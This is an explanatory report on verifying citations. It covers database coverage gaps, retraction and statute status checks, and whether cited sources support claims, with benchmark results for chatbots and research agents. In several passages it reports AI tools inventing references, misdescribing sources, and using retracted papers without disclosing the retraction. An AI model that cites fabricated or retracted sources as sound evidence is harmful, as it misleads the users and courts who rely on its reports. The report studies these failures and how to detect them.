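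A failed lookup is stronger evidence of fabrication when the database is missing fewer real sources of that kind. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 citations are fabricated, that none of the fabrications is in the database, and that 10% of the real citations are missing too. The lookup fails for 50 fabricated citations and 95 real ones, so only about a third of the failures are fabrications. If 0.1% of the real citations were missing, the lookup would fail for about one real citation, and 98% of the failures would be fabrications. A missing case is therefore strong evidence of fabrication if the database has nearly every volume of the series cited. A failed lookup of a Westlaw number is almost no evidence, because CourtListener usually cannot find even genuine ones.

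Better database coverage would make the simplest checks more reliable. Liu and colleagues point to Canada, where the free database CanLII is generally complete for decisions since 2001. A Canadian tribunal wrote that checking whether an AI-cited case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII", but American courts cannot assume that a simple search is enough.

Web search fills some of the gaps. Over a quarter of the candidates that CiteCheck chose came from the web, and without it CiteCheck's accuracy fell to 82.9%. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) also uses web search to distinguish fabrications from papers that OpenAlex has not yet indexed. But a web search can also find copies of a false reference. Court orders that punish lawyers for citing invented cases often repeat the citations, and a published paper may already contain the same fabrication. CiteAudit's judge is therefore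 instructed to reject a match if the only evidence is another paper's reference list.

### Books, reports, translations and dead links

Scholarly databases also have gaps. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) describes a large-scale search that matched 95.1% of references by title. Manual checks showed that when a real reference had no match, it was usually because the source was not academic or the software had misread the title. The unmatched share was fairly stable until ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and that earlier level gives a rough estimate of how often the method fails on real references.

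Much of the trouble comes from grey literature, such as reports, theses, blog posts and other material outside journals and books. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) re-examined 9,281 references from 50 survey papers on AI. After setting aside 269 that were grey literature or impossible to check, automated searches verified 8,645 references and identified 41 more as real works with a faulty identifier. That left 326 that a simple checker might have called fabricated. Closer examination found 189 of these as cited or under a later title. Another 79 were grey literature that the software had not recognised, 19 were real works missing from the databases, and 18 were real works whose entries the software had damaged during extraction. At most 21 of the 326 were fabricated.

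Checking cited books requires different records from checking papers. Partly for this reason, *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) adds Google Books to five other sources. Its software accepts only exact matches, and people check the rest, including references to earlier versions of preprints. This avoids accepting a near-match by mistake but requires more manual work.

Sources in other languages are hard to match even when a database includes them. A writer may translate the title of a Chinese paper into English while the database keeps the original, leaving the two strings with almost no characters in common. Spellings of names also vary between languages. The Russian mathematician usually called Chebyshev in English was often Tschebyscheff in German texts, and the formula above makes the two spellings only 62% similar. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*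 (2026) tests only English-language venues and leaves other scripts to future work. The accuracy figures for most checkers also come from fields that publish mainly in English, so they may not hold for work such as a history paper that relies on Russian archives.

A dead web link can mean that a page has moved or disappeared, or that it never existed. A copy in the Wayback Machine proves that a page once existed at that address, but the lack of a copy proves little. Even if the link works, the page may have changed or may be about something else, so the checker still has to compare its title and author with those in the reference.

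### A verdict of "cannot determine"

A checker that can answer only "real" or "fabricated" has to guess in all these situations, so some systems have a third verdict. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) calls it "Unresolved" and recommends treating such references as high risk until someone has checked them. The paper also warns that some of its "fabricated" labels may be wrong, because preprints, workshop papers and articles from regional journals can be missing from both databases it used.

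CiteTracer's third class, "Potential", is for references with an author's name that may be a nickname or a different spelling, a source that is not academic, or a minor detail that no database records. Giving a language model such a class does not ensure that the model uses it reliably. When Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the same three choices, it misclassified 174 of 271 ambiguous references as fabricated. CiteTracer classified all 271 correctly. It uses separate judges, each with its own instructions, for likely real, ambiguous and likely fabricated references. When Li and colleagues replaced them with a single general judge, the F1 score for the ambiguous class fell from 95.8% to 20.8%.

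Even this design does not fully solve the problem of missing records. If CiteTracer finds no evidence for an academic reference, it sends the reference to the judge for likely fabrications, although a real but unindexed paper would produce the same empty result. A safer rule would call a reference fabricated only if a record contradicts it, or if it is missing from databases that cover nearly all sources of that kind. Other failed searches would count as undetermined, and the report to the user would list the databases searched.

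Undetermined references make more work for people, who may be tempted to let them through. An invented blog post or technical report would be undetermined, as would any invented case with a Westlaw number. CiteTracer did not label 28 of the fabrications in the rejected conference papers as fabricated, and it put all 28 in its "Potential" class. A user who treated that class as a pass would have missed all of them.

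## Checking whether a source has been retracted, amended or superseded

In 1998 *The Lancet* published a paper by Andrew Wakefield and colleagues that suggested a link between the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine and autism. The journal retracted it in 2010. The paper's authors, volume and page numbers have not changed, so a reference to it still passes every existence check. A checker detects the retraction only if it also searches for later records about the paper.

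A language model may not have a record that a source was retracted or corrected. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, estimated that peS2o, a public collection of papers used to train models, contains about 12,200 retracted papers. For 79% of a sample of 145, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction. Gracia also checked a legal training set for errors in European Union laws that had been officially corrected. Of the 2,082 errors the search could test, 95.5% remained uncorrected.

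Gracia then asked five openly released models 59 questions whose answers depended on whether the model used the original or the corrected text. Most answers matched neither version. Of the 127 that matched one, 45% gave the outdated version. When the models were given both passages side by side, they chose the corrected one 53% of the time, about as often as by chance. When each passage also included its date and a label identifying the correction, the four larger models chose correctly at least 99% of the time.

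The study has weaknesses. Gracia co-founded a company that develops the measuring software, and one AI model made nearly all the readings. A legal model trained on the uncorrected texts showed no greater preference for the errors than its base model, so those texts may not have caused the wrong answers.

Models often fail to recognise even famous retractions. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) gave three models without web access the titles and abstracts of 161 widely discussed retracted articles. The models described 82% to 88% of the articles as not retracted, depending on the model. They were told to answer from the title and abstract, which may have made them less likely to draw on their training data. When the models did report a retraction, they often made up the reason.

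### Three steps of a status check

A status check has three steps. The first is to match the source to a record, preferably by its DOI. The second is to read the latest event in that record and its date. The third is to decide whether the change affects the claim the source is cited to support. Software can do most of the first two steps, but the third requires a person or a language model to compare the notice with the sentence that cites the source.

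*The Reactome Knowledgebase 2026* shows how much work that decision can take. Reactome is a database of biological processes, and its scripts found 62 retracted papers among its 39,806 references. The editors judged 51 of them unusable and reviewed the 90 affected reactions. They removed 18, revised 66 and left six unchanged. A program that deleted every affected reaction would have discarded 72 that the editors kept. Reactome tries to base each reaction on at least two independent expert views, which probably helped the editors keep so many.

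### What can happen to a paper after publication

| Event | What happens | What a checker should do |
|---|---|---|
| Retraction | The journal withdraws the paper | Reject it as evidence, unless the reason leaves the finding intact |
| Retraction with replacement | The journal withdraws the paper and publishes a new version | Check the claim against the new version |
| Expression of concern | The editors warn of a possible serious problem | Warn the user |
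| Correction | The journal changes part of the paper | Find out whether the claim uses that part |
| Reinstatement | The journal cancels an earlier retraction | Remove the warning |
| New preprint version | The authors post a revised text | Compare the cited version with the latest |

The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, recommends retraction when there is "clear evidence that the findings are unreliable" (quoted in Demircioğlu, 2025, *Retractions of publications in radiomics*). Journals also retract papers for plagiarism or duplicate publication. A plagiarised result may still be true, in which case the writer should cite the original. Some retractions are entirely the publisher's fault. *Linking citation and retraction data reveals the demographics of scientific retractions* (2025) excludes these, and papers that journals replaced, from its count of retractions among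 highly cited authors.

Retraction notices often give too little information to show why a paper was retracted. Demircioğlu examined 20 retracted papers on computer analysis of medical images and found that 11 of the notices used standard wording that did not make clear what had gone wrong or who was responsible. A checker that cannot find the reason should not use the paper as evidence until someone has looked into it.

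Authors can revise preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. On arXiv, each revision has a version number, but a link without the number leads to the newest version. If a writer took a figure from the first version and the authors changed it in the third, the reference is still correct, but a reader who follows that link finds a different figure. The check must therefore use the same version the writer used. The journal version usually has its own DOI, so the check must also link the preprint's record to the journal version's.

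Web pages change in the same way, often without a public history. *Science has no Shepard's* (2026), a study of retraction records by the consultancy Tesseract Academy, originally reported that one field in Crossref's data held 19 different values. The page now gives 34 and explains the mistake, whereas many pages would show only the new number.

### How a retraction notice travels

The publisher posts a retraction notice and should mark the original article as retracted. It also registers the notice with Crossref, which links it to the article's DOI. Curators of the Retraction Watch database look for notices and record the reasons for each retraction. Crossref (2023) announced that it had acquired this database and made it public. PubMed relabels the article "Retracted Publication". Reference managers, which store researchers' sources, can then warn users that an article has been retracted.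 Zotero, EndNote and Papers do this with Retraction Watch data, according to *Reducing the residue of retractions in evidence synthesis*.

Retraction records differ even within Crossref, which now publishes both its publishers' notices and the Retraction Watch data. Tesseract Academy found 80,705 DOIs marked as retracted in at least one of these sources. Of these, 58,449 (72%) appear in both, 20,458 only in the publishers' notices, and 1,798 only in Retraction Watch. A few gaps come from typing errors. One publisher registered a retraction as a "retration", so a program that searches for "retraction" misses the paper, although its title begins with "RETRACTED".

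Comparisons of several databases can overstate their disagreement about retractions, because a database cannot mark a paper it does not contain. *Assessing the agreement in retraction indexing across 4 multidisciplinary sources* (Schneider et al., 2023) combined the retraction lists of Crossref, Retraction Watch, Scopus and Web of Science. Only 3% of the 49,924 items appeared on all four lists, but when gaps in coverage are not counted as disagreement, the sources disagreed on 21%. Scopus failed to mark 32% of the listed items that it covered, compared with 7% for Crossref and 4% for Web of Science. Some of those omissions may have been correct, because 59 of the 201 items checked by hand were retraction notices, not retracted papers.

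That confusion still affects OpenAlex. Tesseract Academy found that it marks 94.5% of retraction notices as retracted research, including *Nature*'s notice retracting a famous claim of superconductivity near room temperature. A writer who correctly cites the notice to document the retraction would get a false alarm. But among the retracted papers that OpenAlex contains, only 22 of 20,779 lacked the mark.

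Seboe and Sebö (2025), in *Comparing the performance of Retraction Watch Database, PubMed, and Web of Science*, found that Retraction Watch listed 92.8% of the retractions in their sample of medical papers, PubMed 86.3% and Web of Science 83.6%. They recommend combining databases. Retraction Watch includes expressions of concern only selectively, according to *Retraction and correction of scientific articles due to conflicts of interest* (2026), so these are harder to find this way.

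The delay before a retraction appears in a database has been studied less. *What time-lag for a retraction search on PubMed?* (2014) tracked PubMed's count of retraction notices from 2008 and found that it took 35 months to stabilise. PubMed may well be faster now. Retraction marks can also disappear. *Dataset tracking DOIs marked as retracted in Crossref as of April 2023* lists 208 DOIs that were no longer marked as retracted by July 2024. Crossref may have removed incorrect marks or lost correct ones. A checker should therefore record the date of its search and consult the publisher's page when databases conflict.

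A copy of an article saved before its retraction won't show the retraction notice. Even current copies can lack a warning. One study cited in *Reducing the residue of retractions in evidence synthesis* found watermarks on only 39% of retracted papers in emergency medicine. If a user uploads an old PDF to a chatbot, the chatbot has to look up the paper's status elsewhere.

### One retracted paper, two verdicts

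Suppose a report contains these two sentences, each citing Wakefield's paper.

1. The MMR vaccine is associated with autism.
2. The 1998 paper that linked the MMR vaccine to autism is a well-known example of research misconduct.

For both sentences, the existence check shows that the paper is real, and the status lookup shows that *The Lancet* retracted it for falsified data. The first sentence cites the paper as evidence for a finding that the journal has withdrawn, so the checker should reject the citation. The second sentence is about the paper itself and mentions it partly because it was retracted. That citation should pass, although the writer should also cite the retraction notice as the source for the misconduct.

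A count of citations made after a retraction includes both those that rely on the paper and those that discuss its retraction. Tesseract Academy counted 1,171 post-retraction citations of Wakefield's paper and graded all of them as severe, but many may discuss the scandal. Uncritical use still seems to be the norm for retracted papers in general. *Reducing the Inadvertent Spread of Retracted Science* reports that over 94% of post-retraction citations of biomedical papers don't acknowledge the retraction.

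*Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes a score for AI research systems that takes account of the difference:

score = 1 − (retracted citations used as support without a warning) / (all citations used as support).

If there are no supporting citations, the denominator is 1. A review with 40 supporting citations, one of them to Wakefield as evidence, scores 1 − 1/40 = 0.975. If it mentions him only as an example of misconduct, it scores 1. Retracted papers are rare, so a system that never checked for retractions could look almost perfect. *Dead Science Walking* estimates that a system citing broadly from the literature would often score about 0.998. Adding more sound citations would also raise the score.

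### Chatbots and research tools that use retracted papers

An author might ask a chatbot which papers in a reference list have been retracted. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* reports that Konradin Metze and colleagues tested 21 chatbots on this task in 2025. Of the 132 publications on their list, 50 were retracted papers by Joachim Boldt, who has more retractions than any other researcher, and 50 were papers of his that had not been retracted. The remaining 32 were by other people named J. Boldt.

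On average, the chatbots found fewer than half of the retracted papers. They wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's sound papers and about 4.5% of the other authors', which suggests that they relied partly on his reputation. Few papers on an ordinary list are retracted, so most of a chatbot's flags would be false alarms. Looking papers up in a database is a much better way to check for retractions.

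Thelwall and colleagues tested whether ChatGPT mentions a retraction when nobody asks about it. They gave it 217 articles that journals had retracted or that had drawn serious concerns, and asked it to evaluate each one 30 times. According to Retraction Watch, none of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or concern.

Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI misuse of retracted literature*, took 93 retracted stem-cell papers and asked chatbots which study had reached each paper's conclusion. ChatGPT-4o based 74 answers on retracted papers and disclosed the retraction in about 46 of them. Grok 3 used retracted papers in 69 answers and disclosed it in 32. DeepSeek used only one, but it invented references in 82 of its answers. Because the questions were designed to lead to the retracted papers, the fault lay in using them without disclosing the retraction, which ChatGPT-4o did in more than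 a third of those answers and Grok 3 in over half.

In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (2026), Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues used prompts closer to those of ordinary research. They tested the free versions of nine tools between June and September 2025, using 15 retracted articles, ten of them the most cited and five the most recent. For each article, they asked the tools for an overview of its topic, a list of relevant papers and a summary of the article. They then asked whether the article had been retracted, and why.

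ChatGPT 5 did best, giving five correct answers for eight of the 15 articles. SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, which are sold as research tools, did not give five correct answers for any article. In the overviews and lists, Microsoft Copilot included retracted articles without a warning for two of the 15 topics, the fewest of any tool, and SciSpace did so for eight, the most. A tool also got credit when it failed to find the article, so these figures may overstate how carefully the tools checked.

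Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that research tools should exclude retracted papers or clearly flag them, and that general chatbots should flag them because users may want them for historical reasons. Flagging seems better for both, since researchers may also need retracted papers, for example when writing about misconduct.

There is little systematic evidence on how well agents that carry out long research tasks detect retracted sources. In *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works?*, Tay turned the title of a well-publicised retracted paper into a question and put it to eight academic search tools and research agents. Several flagged the retraction, including web-based agents. This shows that a live search can find a retraction notice, but a test using one retracted paper cannot show how reliably it does so.

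The tests used models from 2025 or earlier and small sets of papers, mostly in medicine. Researchers also chose papers they knew to be retracted, so the results do not show how often an ordinary report cites one. As a rough guide, at Reactome's rate of 62 retracted papers in 39,806, a report with 50 references would have about a 7.5% chance of citing at least one, and the chance would probably be higher if the writer were less selective than Reactome.

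### Findings that later studies contradict

A register of retractions is more like Greenleaf's list of overruled cases than a modern citator. It records which papers journals have withdrawn, but if a later experiment fails to reproduce a result, the original paper usually stays in place unmarked. Most citation indexes, like Garfield's, list the later experiment without showing what it found.

Scite, a commercial citation index, tries to supply the missing labels by classifying each citation as supporting, contrasting or mentioning, based on the surrounding text. *Reply to Bakker et al* (Rife, Nicholson and colleagues, 2025) explains that the first two labels require new evidence. For example, a citation counts as contrasting when a brain-imaging study finds no difference between groups and notes that earlier studies had found one. A sentence that calls Wakefield's paper discredited counts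 only as mentioning, because it presents no new results. Scite's labels therefore cannot replace a retraction check.

Contrasting citations could add a great deal to a retraction check. In 2024 Scite had labelled more than 6.4 million citations as contrasting, about a hundred times the number of retractions. Their value depends on how often the labels are right, and the independent evidence on that is hard to interpret. In *Evaluating the Accuracy of scite, a Smart Citation Index*, Bakker, Theis-Mahon and Brown (2023) compared Scite's labels with their own for citations of retracted papers in systematic reviews. They concluded that Scite's accuracy was low, especially for supporting citations.

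Rife and colleagues, who work for Scite's owner, object that the test used different definitions from Scite's. It counted a citation as supporting if the review neither mentioned the retraction nor seriously criticised the research, so even a passing reference in an introduction could count. The objection is sound, because a review that overlooks a retraction doesn't necessarily provide evidence for the finding. But the objection doesn't show how accurate Scite is, and for figures Rife and colleagues refer readers to the company's own evaluation. A fair test would have independent readers apply Scite's definitions to a random sample of citations from many fields.

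Even a correct "contrasting" label needs interpretation. A higher court can end a legal dispute by overruling a case, but a study that contradicts an earlier one may be smaller or worse. A checker can show the user the conflicting studies, but it should not mark a finding as refuted just because one later paper reports a conflicting result.

### Amended statutes and overruled cases

A statute can change while its citation stays the same. In *Ledbetter v. Goodyear* (2007), the US Supreme Court held that the deadline for a complaint about unequal pay ran from the employer's original pay decision. Congress responded in 2009 by amending the statute so that each unequal paycheck starts a new filing period. A brief that quoted the section from a 2008 copy would cite the right section number but omit the new rule. The amendment also displaced the rule in *Ledbetter*, although no court had overruled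 the case.

A status check for a statute has to find the text in force on the relevant date. This is often the date of the events in dispute, so the newest version can be the wrong one. The check also has to cover repeals, which may apply to only part of a section, and court decisions on the statute's validity. Texas left its ban on gay sex in its penal code for many years after the Supreme Court struck it down in *Lawrence v. Texas*, so a program that read only the code would have treated the ban as valid.

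Official corrections are even easier to miss. The French text of a 2002 EU directive on working time in road transport originally required employers to keep records for at least one year, which a correction changed to two. Gracia found the old text still in training data and on the web. A reader who checks a model's answer against the original publication will find the same error there, so they need to check the correction or the EU's consolidated text instead.

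Citators check the status of case law, but their flags can be wrong or concern a different holding. Some commercial products connect a language model to a citator. Lexis+ AI, for example, draws on Shepard's data about how cases treat one another, according to the 2024 annual report of LexisNexis' parent company, as quoted by Tesseract Academy. That should help the product avoid overruled cases, but the description does not show how often it succeeds.

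Zhang and colleagues tested a related skill by giving models the overruling opinion and asking what it had overruled. They also asked whether the older case had overruled the newer one, which is impossible. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected this claim every time, while Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in only 62.7% of the pairs. A model could do well on both tasks and still cite *Bowers* in a brief, because the user's request would not mention *Lawrence*. To measure reliance on overruled cases directly, a test would have to ask for legal arguments on points where the best-known case is no longer good law, without naming that case, and count how often the answer presents it as valid.

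## Checking that the source supports the claim

Legal Tech Monitor's report on Filevine's brief-checking program describes a brief filed in an American court that cited *Watson v. State of California* for the rule that a California statute creates a duty to summon medical care. The opinion holds that the statute gives broad immunity, and Watson lost. The citation would pass an existence check, and would also pass a status check if no later court had disturbed the decision, so finding the mistake would require reading the opinion.

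Human writers also misstate their sources. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2015 review by Jergas of studies that had checked references in medical journals. The review found that 25.4% of references misstated their source, about half of them seriously. Individual studies ranged from 6.7% to over 80%, so the average is only a rough guide.

To catch these errors, a checker has to isolate the claim, obtain the source, find the relevant passage, compare any quotation word for word, and judge whether the passage supports the claim.

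### Isolating the claim

A citation marker does not show how much of the surrounding text the source is meant to support. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI agents that research questions on the web, used software that splits a report into sentences and applies each citation to its own sentence and to any uncited sentences before it in the same passage. If a paragraph has four sentences and one link at the end, the software checks all four against the linked page. If the writer meant the link only for the last sentence, the other three may wrongly count as unsupported.

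Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, used a language model to decide which citations belong to each sentence and whether the sentence needs a citation. This works better on varied writing, but the model can make its own mistakes.

Some claims need more than one source. Suppose a report states that a city's road deaths fell from 120 to 80 in four years, and cites a different yearbook for each figure. Neither yearbook supports the whole sentence. Onweller and colleagues scored each claim against one source at a time, so both citations would probably fail. Hirsch and colleagues tested the cited sources together. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for research reports, also lets its automatic judge combine sources, but does not let it add a premise the sources lack.

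### Obtaining the text

A support check needs the text of the source, which may be behind a paywall. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) tested how much access matters to recent agents. They asked OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5, to find articles that mention the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern linked to severe storms in western Europe. A published review had identified 102 such articles. On the open web, Codex found 42 and Claude Code found 15. When a researcher signed in to the University of Manchester's subscriptions and repeated the prompt, Codex found 82 and Claude Code found 79. The study tested finding articles rather than checking claims, but an agent also needs access to an article to check a claim against it.

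Free articles can also be inaccessible. The American Meteorological Society makes its articles free after a year, but its website blocked Claude Code's automated requests, and before the login Claude Code found none of the society's 11 articles on the list. The site did not block Codex, which found eight. The journal *Weather* offers most of its text from before about 2005 only as scanned images, which an agent cannot search for a phrase.

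*DeepSciVerify* (2026) describes a checker that reads the abstract first, since abstracts are usually free, and looks for the full paper only if the abstract does not settle the question. This saves time, but a paper may state an important limit only in its main text, and the checker could then pass an overstated claim. Many published tests would not reveal this problem because, as *RefVerifier* (2026) points out, several standard test sets compare claims only with abstracts.

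In law, an agent can sometimes find a copy of an opinion outside the usual databases. One brief in the Princeton benchmark cited *Alamar Ranch v. County of Boise* for the rule that a reasonable accommodation must benefit disabled people and not just the person requesting it. CourtListener had no record of the opinion. GPT-5 tried the name and the database number, then searched the web for the rule and found the opinion on a government site. The text confirmed the rule, but GPT-5 could not check the page number.

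If the checker can't find a copy of the source, it can't determine whether the source supports the claim. *CompareDR* therefore has a separate label for insufficient material and instructs its judge not to treat a failure to obtain a source as a contradiction.

### Finding the passage

A pinpoint citation should lead to the exact passage, but free copies of American opinions often lack the official page numbers, which come from commercial publishers. A checker using such a copy can confirm that a sentence appears in the opinion but not that it appears on the cited page. Filevine works around this by adding licensed page numbers to the opinions it takes from CourtListener.

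Without page numbers, the checker has to search the whole text. That is easy for a quotation but harder for a paraphrase, which may share few words with the original. One solution is to make the writing model supply an exact quotation for every claim. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested this with medical claims. Most models did it well, but three small ones, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4.1 mini and GLM-4.7 Flash, failed to attach an exact quotation to more than 40% of their claims. Even an exact quotation may not support the claim beside it.

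The checker also has to work out whose view the passage expresses. Judges describe the parties' arguments and the lower court's reasoning before giving their own, and a dissent may follow the court's opinion. One brief in Filevine's test asserted that a federal appeals court had held that disability law prohibits "100% healed" policies, which bar employees from returning to work until they have fully recovered. The phrase appears in the opinion, but only in the plaintiff's request to return to full duty. A checker relying on a word search would find it and might pass the citation. Filevine's chief executive told Legal Tech Monitor that false support often comes from a dissent or from the history of the case.

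Scientific papers mention many subjects that they do not study. Al Kalbani and colleagues gave three AI tools all 102 articles and asked how important the Spanish plume was to each article. The tools identified the 18 articles that discussed it in substance, but they classified between 40% and 79% of the 84 passing mentions as substantial. A checker with the same tendency might accept a paper as evidence for a topic that the paper mentions only in passing.

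### Comparing quotations

Software can compare a quotation with the source character by character, but it first has to remove harmless differences such as line breaks and curly quotation marks. It must also allow for the legal conventions for marking changes to a quotation. Square brackets in "[T]he parties' dispute" show that the writer changed a small letter to a capital, and an ellipsis marks omitted words.

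After this clean-up, even a small difference may matter. A brief quoted *Shcherbakovskiy v. Da Capo Al Fine* as requiring fault "of the sanctioned party", but the court had written "of the deponent" (the person giving sworn testimony). In another case, a lawyer inserted the word "first" into a quotation from a mortgage lending statute whose time limit runs from the violation, then used the altered text to argue that claims covering two tax years were too late.

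Other changes are trivial. When Liu and colleagues at Princeton reviewed their benchmark, they found briefs that differed from the source only in details such as "fact checking" and "factchecking". They decided not to penalise a checker for either flagging or ignoring these. It seems best to show the user both versions with the difference marked.

### Judging support

A source may support only part of a claim, in which case *CompareDR* uses the verdict "partial". Its other verdicts are "supported", "contradicted" and "insufficient material". The judge considers separately whether the claim is true. A claim can be true and have good evidence elsewhere, but a source that never mentions the claim still doesn't support it.

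A writer can also describe a source accurately and still misuse it. *LegalCiteTrust* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for Chinese legal research reports, therefore scores two qualities separately. Fidelity means that the report describes the source correctly, including its conditions and exceptions. Applicability means that the source supports the particular claim. A report that correctly summarises a rule about written contracts but cites it for a conclusion about all contracts would pass on fidelity and fail on applicability.

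VeriCite, a dataset by Liu, Zhou and colleagues, divides errors more finely, into nine categories. It contains 1,453 citations, 504 of them correct. Some errors, such as a changed number or a reversed finding, can be found by comparing the claim directly with the source. Others take more understanding to detect. For example, a paper about sentiment on Twitter does not support a claim about all social media, and a general finding does not support a claim that it holds only for one group.

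They tested eight models, including the recent GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Errors that required understanding to detect were the hardest for all of them. Letting a model reason before answering raised its F1 score, averaged over the categories, by 13.0 points when it had to name the type of error, but by only 1.4 points when the answers were reduced to correct or incorrect. Reasoning may therefore help more with explaining an error than with noticing it. The models received the relevant passage with each citation, so the test covered only the final judgement. Researchers had created most of the errors deliberately, and real ones may be less clear-cut.

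### The Princeton benchmark

The benchmark by Liu and colleagues tests the whole process, from extracting citations to judging them. It has 1,300 short texts containing 4,499 citations, of which 1,107 are bad. A thousand of the texts are excerpts from 245 briefs filed in federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021. Liu and colleagues inserted errors into half of these excerpts by changing volume and page numbers, swapping case names, and using a language model to alter quotations and descriptions. Each of the other 300 texts is a language model's statement of what one case decided, taken from a 2024 study by Dahl and colleagues. Liu and colleagues checked these statements against Westlaw and found only 42 correct.

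The models first received each text with instructions to list the bad citations. The same models then ran as agents that could look up cases, search the web and search within an opinion. The agent kept a written record of every citation, quotation and description in the text, marked each as correct, fabricated or pending, and updated the record after every action. Another agent design, which kept no such record, lost track of its decisions during long checks.

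On the 390 texts reserved for testing, the agent raised GPT-5's recall from 63.1% to 82.8% and its precision from 42.9% to 47.6%. More than half of its flags were still wrong, partly because it flagged some genuine citations that CourtListener lacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash also gained about 20 percentage points of recall as an agent, but its precision fell from 27.8% to 20.2%.

The following table gives the agents' recall for each type of error.

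| Type of error | Number in the benchmark | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No such case | 158 | 100.0% | 90.3% | 96.8% |
| Wrong case name | 189 | 97.1% | 85.3% | 94.1% |
| Wrong pinpoint | 177 | 18.2% | 16.4% | 25.5% |
| Altered quotation | 167 | 82.6% | 67.4% | 32.6% |
| Misdescribed content | 416 | 84.0% | 55.7% | 49.6% |

All three models did well on errors that a lookup can expose. GPT-5's advantage came from errors in quotations and content, which it could only check by reading the opinion. It spent 46.6% of its actions searching within opinions it had already retrieved, compared with 16.4% for Qwen3-8B, the weakest of the five models tested.

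In Liu and colleagues' results, every model had by far its lowest recall on wrong pinpoints, and four of the five also did worse on altered quotations than on misdescribed content. These results do not support their conclusion that misdescribed content is the hardest type to detect "across all systems". Liu and colleagues may mean that checking content requires the most judgement, whereas models miss wrong pinpoints mainly for lack of page numbers. With page numbers, a simple program could probably catch most wrong pinpoints for quotations.

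The benchmark may also make misdescribed content look easier to detect than it is. About 62% of the examples of misdescribed content (258 of 416) come from the 300 model-written statements. Each statement has one citation to check, and 86% of them are wrong, so a model that rejected all of them would have perfect recall on that part. In a real brief, a slight overstatement may appear among dozens of accurate descriptions.

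### Why the agent missed errors

Liu and colleagues examined GPT-5's mistakes in detecting invented cases, wrong names and altered quotations. A quarter of the misses occurred because the agent reached its 30-step limit before it had checked everything. It reached that limit on 36.7% of the test texts, although the median text has only two citations.

Many of GPT-5's steps were wasted. On 31.8% of the texts, it looked up the same citation more than once, and on 39.0% it repeated an identical search within an opinion. It often did this after finding nothing, when it should have reached a verdict or moved on. On 10.5% of the texts, it found the passage and then searched again in slightly different words. If the second search failed, it sometimes treated a citation it had already confirmed as doubtful. Fixed rules that save each result and block repeated searches could prevent much of this.

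Another 21.4% of the missed errors came from unreliable behaviour. The agent stopped before it had checked every citation, overlooked some of the text connected to a citation, or returned its answer in the wrong format. A higher step limit would not fix these problems. A program could compare the final answer with the list of extracted citations and send the agent back to any it had skipped.

Long briefs would make the problems worse. The longest brief Liu and colleagues collected has more than 1,000 citations. GPT-5 averaged 16.9 steps on texts with about 3.5 citations each, so at the same rate it would need roughly 5,000 steps for that brief.

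Some of the agent's apparent false alarms were real errors that lawyers had made before ChatGPT existed. In their summary for general readers, the Princeton team mention a brief that gave volume 216 instead of 276, and another that quoted "jurisdiction over all civil proceedings" where the source has "jurisdiction of all". They found more than ten such mistakes and corrected the benchmark's answers. So even carefully edited briefs are an imperfect standard for measuring false alarms.

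GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and newer models would probably waste fewer steps and judge content better. They would still need access to page numbers to catch most wrong pinpoint citations.

### Filevine's test on court filings

Filevine tested its brief checker on real filings rather than filings with inserted errors. According to Legal Tech Monitor, which saw the company's unpublished paper, Filevine started with 1,314 matters in which a judge had identified citations that AI might have invented. It kept only federal filings by lawyers, which left 103, and it had the necessary records for 68 of those. The checker read each brief without web access, so that it could not find news reports about the case. Filevine then compared the results with the judge's order.

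The 68 briefs contained 2,073 citations. The checker verified 61.8% and flagged the other 38.2% for a lawyer to review. It marked 8.4% of all citations as severe, meaning the citation led to the wrong case or to no case, or the brief misdescribed the holding. Every brief had at least one flagged citation.

These percentages are flag rates and do not measure accuracy. Suppose 300 of the 2,073 citations were bad. A checker that flagged 792 citations, including all 300 bad ones, would have a flag rate of 38.2%, a recall of 100% and a precision of 38%. Another checker could flag 792 citations but include only 100 of the bad ones. Its flag rate would be the same, but its recall would be 33% and its precision 13%. To tell such checkers apart, someone has to read the sources behind the flagged citations and at least a sample of the verified ones.

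Some of the flags also concerned authorities that the checker could not open, and these may have been sound. A judge had already found a problem in every matter, so a flag on every brief is no surprise. To find out how often the checker raises false alarms, the company would also need to run it on briefs without known problems.

Filevine compared the flags with the errors identified in the court orders, and reports that its checker caught the same defects. This comparison is better evidence of high recall than the flag rate is. However, it covers only errors that a judge had noticed, and judges probably miss subtle misdescriptions more often than other errors.

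### How often sources support research agents' claims

Onweller and colleagues asked 14 models to research 130 questions and write reports with links. For each claim, they checked whether the link worked, whether the page was relevant and whether it supported the claim. They used automatic judges for the last two checks. These are the results for five of the models.

| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
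|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

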